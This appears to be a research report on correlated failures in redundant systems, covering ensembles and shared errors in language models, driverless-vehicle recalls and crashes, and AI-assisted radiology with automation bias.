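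Misleading cues are harder to notice because they improve test results. Suppose dermatologists usually place a ruler beside a skin mark when they suspect cancer. A network trained on their photographs can score well by detecting rulers, and so can four more networks trained from different starting weights. All five may then confidently classify a cancer as harmless if the photograph has no ruler. A test set from the same clinic would not expose the problem, because rulers are associated with cancer in those photographs too.

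Some inputs contain too little information. In Cao and colleagues' data, both detectors missed 82% of the distant pedestrians who reflected few laser pulses. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) also found, on nuScenes, that every detector it examined did better on more clearly visible pedestrians. Eckhardt and Lee described the same variation in difficulty for software. Another network cannot restore information that the sensor never recorded, but a different sensor or a later frame may supply it.

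### Do ensembles still warn under distribution shift?

Shared causes matter most when conditions change, and researchers disagree about how much an ensemble helps then. The best-known evidence that it helps is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019), which compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on images with increasing blur, noise and other damage. Every method became less reliable as the damage increased, but deep ensembles stayed the most reliable on most measures, and about five members gave most of the benefit.

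In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe and colleagues questioned whether ensembles perform better on unfamiliar images because their members differ. An ensemble is usually more accurate than one of its members, and this greater accuracy might explain the improvement instead. The researchers found that a single larger network could match the ensemble's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and performance under distribution shift.

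The two results are compatible. Ovadia and colleagues show that an ensemble usually improves on a single network of the same size, and Abe and colleagues show that a larger network can provide the same improvement. An engineer with a fixed computing budget should therefore compare an ensemble with the best single network the same hardware can run.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues give a reason an ensemble might still provide a useful warning. They trained networks that differed only in their random choices during training. The networks scored almost equally well on ordinary test images but diverged on unfamiliar ones, such as retinal photographs from a camera type absent from the training data. Several solutions fit the training data, and the random choices determined which one each network learned.

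An ensemble can detect a shift only if its networks diverge in this way. In the ruler example, the ensemble can warn of a problem if two networks rely on the ruler and three on the skin, but not if all five rely on the ruler. An engineer cannot tell from ordinary test scores which situation applies, because both ensembles would score well.

Later results are mixed. Referring cases by uncertainty did not work on the Indian retinal photographs in Band and colleagues' study. But Patel and Jung's ensemble still ranked its detections well in rain, even when a fixed threshold failed.

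Choi and colleagues' eye tests also involved a shift, since the training and test photographs came from different sources. Models with different encoders had their lowest correlations on these two tasks, 0.23 and 0.31, so models don't necessarily fail together on images from a new source. But the rise to about 0.6 after retraining shows that this can depend on the training method. Overall, the evidence supports using an ensemble as one possible warning of unfamiliar conditions, after testing it on real examples of the changes the engineer expects. It doesn't justify assuming that conditions are familiar when the models agree.

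### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions to test whether language models from different companies make the same mistakes. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

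| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. Some similarities had no public explanation. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying models from two suppliers therefore does not guarantee that the models are different.

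More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for the company that made each model and, where they knew it, the model's design. On Helm, their statistical model predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate. The rise on Hugging Face is smaller, from about 40% to 45%.

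Better models answer the easier questions correctly, so a larger share of the questions they get wrong have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models can both give the right answer and still be counted as sharing an error. A higher rate of shared errors therefore does not necessarily mean that better models work more alike.

When both are wrong, two better models may be more likely to give the same wrong answer than two weaker ones, but they can still share fewer errors in total. For example, if two weaker models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, they agree on a wrong answer for 12% of all questions. If two better models are both wrong on only 8% and agree on 74% of those, the total is about 6%. The better pair is safer overall, but comparing its answers exposes a smaller share of the cases in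 which both are wrong (26% instead of 40%).

Newer systems still tend to make the same mistakes. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult cases from real patients. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent, which implies an error correlation of roughly 0.2. On 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, and all seven missed the second fracture on one hip X-ray. None of the systems' wrong answers expressed any doubt. The cases were chosen for their difficulty, so the results do not show how often the systems would fail together on ordinary patients.

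In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample, having 12 language models write solutions to 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain they calculated for programs that fail independently. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

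Pairing models from different families can lower the correlation between their errors without making the pair much safer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 language models judge whether claims were true. They used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

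These models made so many errors that, by the joint failure formula, they would often have erred together even if their errors were independent. Correlation accounted for only about half of the false claims that both accepted. For such models, choosing a more accurate partner can help more than choosing one from another family. Correlation matters more when failures are rare, so this experiment does not show that a hospital or carmaker can ignore it in a highly reliable system.

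Gorbett and colleagues also looked for ways to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share at least one error. This check misses cases where both models consistently choose the wrong claim. A classifier trained to detect shared errors from the models' internal activity had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

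## Where has redundancy failed on the road?

Outsiders cannot see each model's answer in vehicles on public roads, as researchers could in the experiments on shared mistakes, because developers rarely publish how many models their systems run or how they combine the results. Most of the public evidence comes from safety recalls. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect, including one in software, files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Three driverless taxi operators have filed most of the relevant reports: Alphabet's Waymo, Amazon's Zoox, and Cruise, which General Motors owned.

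In most of these reports, the company left the space for the cause of the defect blank or entered "NR", for "not reported". The companies usually described the faulty behaviour elsewhere on the form, but did not say how many models examined the scene or whether they agreed. The recalls therefore do not prove that all the members of an ensemble ever made the same mistake, but they do show that redundant systems can share other things, such as a software version or a later processing step.

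An automated vehicle perceives the scene, predicts where other road users will go next, and then plans its own motion. Extra sensors and perception models add redundancy only to the first stage. If they all feed one prediction program, a mistake in that program can cause a crash even when every sensor works.

### One software version in many cars

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The truck was driving straight along the center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

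According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. The wheels at its trailing end were turned to one side, so the pickup stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the truck. Waymo did not report the predicted motion. One possibility is that the software predicted the pickup would swing in behind the truck, as towed vehicles normally do, and leave the lane clear.

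The second car was not an independent check because it ran the same software. Two copies of one program that meet nearly the same scene will almost always both fail or both succeed, so the correlation between their failures is close to 1. The first collision did not protect the second car either, because Waymo did not begin updating its cars until December 20, nine days after that collision. It finished on January 12.

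The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. A software fault is present in every car that runs the affected version, whereas a bad batch of brake parts might affect a few cars in every hundred. Adding cars that run the same software adds no redundancy, and a larger fleet encounters difficult scenes more often.

Waymo's problems with freeway construction zones in 2026 involved many more cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs they did not recognise, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone in May, which would be a perception error, or put too much weight on avoiding other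 freeway hazards, which would be a planning error. Waymo did not specify which explanation applied to which car.

Twelve of these 13 events fell on two days. If the cars had failed independently, the events would probably have been more spread out. Each of the seven cars that drove into roadworks was a danger to the workers, but if all seven entered the same roadworks, which Waymo did not specify, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven about how often the software meets a scene it can't handle. Patel and Jung had the same problem with successive video frames of the same cars.

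With Waymo's fix, the cars slow down when the software detects that they may be in a construction zone, much as Vogt and colleagues proposed for uncertain camera images. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help. By June 29, all of its driverless cars had the new software.

Further incidents followed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. The company issued a new recall, which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo had not found a remedy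 by late November and reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. The recall covers two generations of Waymo's driving system, which suggests a fault in something they share. The published accounts do not establish that the autumn incidents had the same cause as the spring ones.

### When a later step misjudges what the sensors found

An articulated bus has two sections with a flexible joint between them. On March 23, 2023, one of these buses pulled out of a stop in San Francisco in front of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise described what followed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023):

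1. The software perceived both sections of the bus.
2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid its front section from the car.
3. The bus slowed down.
4. The software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward with the traffic, and that the rear section would move with it.
5. The car began to brake too late and hit the back of the bus.

The sensors had detected the bus, and its rear section was directly ahead. Cruise did not report the speed they measured for that section. If they measured its slowing well, more sensors would not have helped, because their readings would have gone to the same prediction step. Otherwise, a better sensor might have helped. The faulty code had been in use for ten weeks, and Cruise replaced it in all 300 affected systems two days after the collision.

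On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions. The pole had to stand within the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driving surface. The perception software had to give it a low "damage score". The pole had to be in the car's intended path, and there had to be no other object nearby that the car would avoid.

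Waymo did not define the damage score. It presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would cause, so that a car does not brake hard for a paper bag. The existence of a score implies that the system detected something where the pole stood but scored it wrongly. Waymo did not name the sensors that detected the pole, so it is unknown whether data from a camera and a lidar agreed.

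This recall comes closest to showing a joint failure of two safeguards. Either a high damage score or a hard edge on the map would probably have kept the car away from the pole, so both had to be wrong. The two errors may have been unrelated, or the alley may have been difficult for both safeguards, because poles in alleys can stand in the roadway without a kerb around them. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, this kind of shared difficulty makes joint failures more common. Waymo corrected both safeguards by changing the software and adding hard edges near poles to its maps.

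A post on a vehicle-safety blog, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suggests how a low score for a utility pole may have got through peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests that Waymo's cars could drive down the middle of the alley without difficulty, and that the fault mattered only when a car pulled over where there was a pole. If so, repeated tests of normal driving in alleys would not have revealed it.

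In the incidents that led to Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025, the cars detected the bus and started to respond correctly. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. The software also tries to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

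Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that all sensors remained fully functional and no collisions occurred. The feature for keeping out of the way predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before. Like the retrained network that Bloomfield and colleagues studied, the updated software made mistakes that the earlier version had not. Redundant sensors offered no protection, since the cars had already detected the bus.

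Waymo finished installing a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles on November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

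NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, and they may have several causes. According to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, a remote worker in Michigan misidentified the bus in at least one school-bus violation. That error occurred in the human channel and was not the software fault that Waymo's recall addressed. Waymo states that it has received no citations since March 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's document, the total number of incidents is confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much the fix helped.

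Two other recalls also involved errors after detection. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. Zoox recalled software that could make a wrong prediction when another vehicle approached slowly from the side and then stopped, according to *Recall 25E029000* (2025).

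| Recall | What the system detected | What went wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, articulated bus | Both sections of the bus | It predicted that the slowing bus would keep moving |
| Waymo, utility pole | An object at the pole's position | It gave the object a low damage score, and the map had no hard edge |
| Waymo, school buses | The bus | It treated the car as an obstruction and drove on |
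| Waymo, flooded roads | A lane that might be impassable | It slowed the car but did not stop it |
| Zoox, vehicle from the side | The other vehicle | It predicted the vehicle's movement wrongly |

Adding more models to a perception ensemble would probably not have prevented these errors, but an ensemble at the prediction stage might have prevented some of them. If one model had predicted the bus's motion from its visible rear section and another from its hidden front section, their disagreement could have made the car slow down earlier. None of the companies reported whether it used such an arrangement.

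### Smoke and blocked views

The surroundings can also affect several sensors at once. Zoox described one such case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene where emergency crews had not yet put out cones. The vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed. Zoox found no injuries or similar events, and it updated the software in all 105 affected vehicles.

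Smoke is a standard example of a common cause because it can scatter both the light that a camera needs and the laser pulses of a lidar. Radar uses much longer waves, which pass through smoke more easily. Zoox described its defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" and did not name any affected sensor, so it is unclear whether smoke blinded the cameras and lidar together.

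That description fits at least two explanations. The smoke may have hidden the fire scene from several sensors at once, which would be a common-cause failure of redundant sensing. Or the sensors may have registered the smoke clearly, but the software lacked a suitable response. Zoox fixed the problem by improving the software's existing ability to detect smoke, without changing any sensors. The sensors therefore probably supplied enough information to detect the smoke, even if they could not show what was behind it. This suggests that the second explanation is at least partly correct, but the report does not confirm it.

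The right fix depends on whether the sensors or the software failed. If smoke blinds several sensors, the vehicle needs one that works in smoke, or it needs to avoid smoke. If the sensors detect the smoke but the software does not respond, adding a sensor might not fix the problem.

A blocked view can also be a common cause of failure across sensors. All the sensors on a vehicle view the road from roughly the same place, so a van that hides a pedestrian from the camera will often hide the pedestrian from the lidar too. One of Waymo's two November 2026 recalls followed a collision of this general kind. Claims Journal reports that a car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Neither the article nor Waymo's statement in it identifies the obstruction or explains what the software did while the officer was out of sight.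 As with the front of the San Francisco bus, the system had to respond to something it had seen earlier but could no longer see. A second sensor beside the first would seldom help with that, though one in a different position might.

Cruise recalled its software because vehicles sometimes braked unexpectedly when other road users followed closely behind. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, Cruise names two causes, reduced sensor precision at very short range and a mistaken response to an apparent danger ahead. Such false alarms can cause rear-end collisions. Under the any rule, a vehicle brakes if either channel reports a danger, so adding channels that lose precision at the same range could make this problem worse.

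### Backups with gaps, and a backup switched off

A backup can work as designed and still leave some cases uncovered. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox describes a rare fault in which a stopped or very slow vehicle could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then drive off. A separate, parallel system detects impacts and alerts remote staff, who can check before the vehicle moves. This protects a person the vehicle has just knocked down, but someone who fell beside it without touching it is protected only by the perception system.

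The 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a developer removes a backup. On the night of March 18, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a detailed account in 2019, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

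The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the vehicle was roughly 110 metres away, and lidar did so less than half a second later. But the software changed its classification of her several times, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross in front of the vehicle. Uber had also not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

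The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were making the vehicle brake unnecessarily. Two kinds of sensor had detected the pedestrian, but a single program processed the results from both.

The Volvo also came with its own automatic emergency braking, which used separate sensors and software. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. The company told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize between two sets of commands. These are real engineering problems, since channels that interfere with each other are not independent, but switching off Volvo's system left the vehicle without a second automatic channel. Volvo later simulated the crash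 with its braking system on, using 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The vehicle avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour before hitting her in the other three.

The last safeguard was the operator, who was looking at a phone instead of watching the road. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

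### Fleet crash rates

A list of failures does not show how often automated vehicles fail, because a large fleet will produce some failures even if each mile is very safe. NHTSA's *Investigation* PE25013, which opened the agency's first school-bus inquiry, reports that Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn. NHTSA concluded from this mileage that the fleet had probably passed stopped school buses before the incident that prompted the inquiry.

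Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the recalled school-bus behaviour, all from a period of about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. This rate is a poor guide to the danger because most of those miles involved no school bus and the police do not see every violation. The share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally would be more useful, but Waymo has not published how many stopped school buses its cars encountered.

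The newest crash figure comes from Waymo itself, which states that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, as Rivers reports. The estimate depends on what counts as serious and on whether the human drivers in the comparison use similar roads at similar times. Even with some error in the comparison, a difference this large would make it unlikely that shared faults have made the fleet more dangerous than human drivers. But the figure covers the whole vehicle, including its maps, its planning software and Waymo's choice of where to drive, so it does not show how much of the benefit comes from redundant sensors or whether an ensemble contributed.

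Crash rates also leave out failures that did not cause a collision. Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled school-bus behaviour or the closed-lane incidents of autumn 2026, so they do not raise its crash rate. Yet a car that passes a school bus while children are getting off is dangerous even if it misses them. Some crashes are still unexplained. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

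Deaths are too rare for the mileage to show much. Gottschalk and colleagues' best case for human drivers in Germany was one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, or about 155 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 465 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. At two million miles a week, Waymo's total would have reached only about 240 million by the end of November 2026, though the true figure is probably higher because the fleet has grown.

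Those miles also come from many versions of the software. The fleet had driven more than 100 million miles on earlier versions before the release that caused the school-bus problem, which reached most of the fleet within weeks. Even if that release had been much more dangerous than the earlier ones, an average over the fleet's whole history would barely have changed.

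## Where has redundancy failed in diagnosis?

Hospitals can study joint failures more closely than outsiders can in automated vehicles, because hospitals keep the images and the original reports. Researchers can run a program on old scans and count the patients whom both the program and the doctors missed. The two channels in a clinic are usually a program and a human reader. They can fail together because the same patients are hard for both, or because the reader sees the program's wrong answer and changes a correct judgement.

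### Bleeds that radiologists and software both missed

The most useful overlap figures come from *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026), which compared three programs on 3,902 head CT scans from August to December 2022 at a large emergency hospital in Stockholm. An on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had originally reported on each scan, and a fully qualified radiologist had done so within a few days. An expert reviewed the 385 scans on which at least one program or radiologist had reported a possible bleed, and 176 of them showed a bleed.

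The first reader missed 24 of the 176. The table shows how many of those 24 each of the other channels also missed, and how many it would have missed if its errors were independent of the first reader's. The joint failure formula gives the correlations.

| Channel | Bleeds missed, of 176 | Missed among the first reader's 24 | Expected if independent | Error correlation with first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
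| System A | 68 (39%) | 18 (75%) | 9 | 0.30 |
| System B | 64 (36%) | 21 (88%) | 9 | 0.42 |
| System C | 17 (10%) | 7 (29%) | 2 | 0.26 |
| Second reader | 8 (5%) | 8 (33%) | 1 | 0.55 |

System B found 64% of all the bleeds but only three of the 24 that the first reader missed. Adding it to the first reader would have raised sensitivity from 86.4% to 88.1%. A program with the same accuracy but errors independent of the first reader's would be expected to catch about 15 of the 24, raising sensitivity to 95%.

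System C, made by Aidoc, also shared more misses with the first radiologist than chance would predict, but it missed so few bleeds overall that it still helped a great deal. Together, the first radiologist and system C found 169 bleeds, a sensitivity of 96.0%, while the two radiologists together found 168. System C missed twice as many bleeds as the second radiologist, but it added just as much to the first radiologist's reading because the first radiologist had found more of the bleeds it missed. The second radiologist may have read the first one's report, which could explain some of the overlap in their misses.

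The 96.0% figure assumes that the radiologist accepts every correct alert and dismisses every false one. Even if the radiologist had believed all 39 of System C's false alarms, specificity would have fallen from 99.4% to no lower than 98.4%. Dismissing correct alerts would matter more, because the whole gain consists of 17 bleeds that a radiologist had already overlooked. The bleeds that the radiologists missed were mostly thin, shallow collections of blood over the top of the brain, which a doctor could easily overlook again or dismiss.

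The figures for system A are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. In one table, it found three of the first reader's 24 misses, while another implies six. The table above uses six because, according to the text, the programs together flagged all 24, and finds of 3, 3 and 17 would total only 23.

These counts omit any bleed that all five channels missed, because the researchers treated the 3,517 scans that all five called clear as true negatives and did not check them again. They consider it unlikely that many important bleeds escaped five readings, which is reasonable, but even a few would change the overlap considerably. If 10 of those scans contained a bleed, the first reader would have missed 34 bleeds, and system C would have missed 17 of those, or 50% instead of 29%. The correlation between their errors would rise from 0.26 to 0.48. The study therefore shows that channels share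 failures, but it is weaker evidence that they share only a few.

*Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) found a similar pattern with different products at a hospital in Seoul. It tested four programs on 436 emergency scans, 52 of which showed a bleed. Each program missed between four and eight bleeds, all of them small. The median volume of the missed bleeds was less than a twentieth that of the bleeds the programs found. The paper does not report how many bleeds all four missed, but a hospital that bought a second of these programs should not expect it to make up for the first one's main weakness. Fang and colleagues' monitoring networks had the same weakness as the program they were checking.

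### How a program can change the reader's answer

The Stockholm radiologists never saw the programs' output, so their errors most likely overlapped with the software's because the same cases were difficult for both. In a working clinic, the reader usually sees the output and may accept the machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. This tendency, called automation bias, can make the reader repeat the software's error.

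Researchers at City University in London studied this problem twenty years ago with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a human reader to examine. The reader then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treated the reader and the software as two redundant channels. If the reader forms an opinion first and only then looks at the marks, the chance that both overlook a cancer is the product of their separate chances plus a covariance, as in Littlewood and Miller's model of software. But readers may not work that way, so the researchers proposed a more general formula:

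P(reader fails) = P(reader fails | CAD right) × P(CAD right) + P(reader fails | CAD wrong) × P(CAD wrong).

The vertical bar means "given that". The difference between the two conditional probabilities shows how closely the reader's success follows the software's. It does not show why, because both will miss a cancer that is hard to see, even if the reader ignores the software's marks.

The formula also implies a limit on how much better software can help. In the researchers' worked example, which uses invented but realistic numbers, readers miss 18.9% of cancers. Making CAD fail a tenth as often on easy cancers, which are 90% of the total, lowers the miss rate only to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowers it to 17.1%. Perfect software would still leave it at 16.6% unless readers changed how they responded to correct marks.

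Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, measured how readers perform when CAD is wrong. They chose 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had failed to mark correctly, and mixed them with 30 normal cases. Twenty readers examined the mammograms with CAD and 19 others without it.

| What CAD did | Cancers | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD |
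|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 46% | 21% |

Readers who worked without CAD missed 54% of the cancers that the software left unmarked and 10% of those it marked correctly. The marks cannot explain this gap of 44 percentage points, because these readers never saw them. With CAD, the gap was 60 points. On these figures, shared difficulty accounts for about three-quarters of the link between the readers' failures and the software's, and the software's influence on the readers accounts for the rest.

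Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The readers with CAD recalled fewer women in every category, including women whose cancers the software had marked correctly, so they may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But that would not explain why the difference was largest for unmarked cancers. The readers with CAD were also not less qualified, since 12 of the 20 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 in the other group.

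All the readers with CAD had used it in an earlier trial, where it was much more sensitive. They had also learned that it marked about two areas per case, most of them harmless. Under those conditions, a blank image is quite good evidence that a woman is healthy, so it is reasonable to rely on it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader who does so could miss a cancer by searching a blank image less thoroughly, or by deciding that a doubtful area must be harmless because the software had not marked it. In the second case, the reader is using CAD to diagnose, which it was never meant to do.

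In an earlier trial, 50 readers each examined 180 mammograms twice, once with computer-aided detection (CAD) and once without. The trial found no average effect of CAD. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the results and found opposite effects that had cancelled out. CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less skilled readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, but lowered that of the six most skilled by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest. The software had marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the hardest.

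The larger figure comes from about 90 decisions by six people, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the results. They also selected the six by their scores without CAD, and people with unusually good scores tend to do slightly worse the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the drop, because readers' skill scores were not clearly related to their sensitivity. An independent study of older software found a smaller effect in the same direction. According to Patient Care's *Mammograms Meaning Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, CAD barely changed sensitivity for cancers it had marked (82.7% without it, 83.1% with it), but sensitivity for unmarked cancers fell from 37.4% to 30.1%.

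### Automation bias with newer systems

Modern programs are far more accurate than the CAD of 2004, which gives readers better reason to trust them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

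| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these percentages directly to clinics, because the AI was simulated and was wrong on 12 of 40 cases. The experiment also measured exact grades, but a radiologist who picks a neighbouring grade might still recommend the right next step.

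In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested how a commercial AI product affected recall decisions. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that the readers' median sensitivity on those 14 fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to between five and six.

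Eye tracking offers some evidence about the two mechanisms Alberdi and colleagues proposed. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. These differences are small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so less thorough searching seems unlikely to explain all of it. Some readers probably saw the abnormality but were reassured because the AI had not marked it.

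Part of the fall may have another cause. Among 14 healthy women whose images the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. If the readers had just copied the AI, this share should have fallen. Perhaps they became less willing to recall anyone in the second round, as the CAD readers in the 2004 study may have been. The scores displayed beside the AI's marks may also have reassured them. In one healthy case, the AI's three marks carried scores of only 10% and 35%, and the number of readers who marked a false alarm fell from six to two.

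A reader can also diagnose a case correctly but follow the machine's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation that gave trainee radiologists wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, the trainees still chose the follow-up that matched the wrong estimate. A study that records only the reader's diagnosis would miss this failure.

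### When readers overrule the AI

Not every human reader defers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, the second reader saw the marks of a first reader, either another radiologist or a commercial AI system, and made the final decision. The researchers randomly chose the type of first reader and whether to tell the second reader which type it was.

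Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong opinion when it came from the AI. Telling them who had read the images first raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Their greater willingness to overrule the AI is the opposite of automation bias, and it was sensible because the AI had produced more false alarms than the radiologists. Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits and 46% of those about tiny ones, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. Large calcium deposits often look plainly harmless, whereas a mass is harder to rule out without more tests, so the human check worked least well on the most ambiguous images.

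Scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 of the AI's correct marks on cancers. They dismissed no cancer that a human first reader had found. Final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did, although the AI and the radiologists had been about equally sensitive as first readers.

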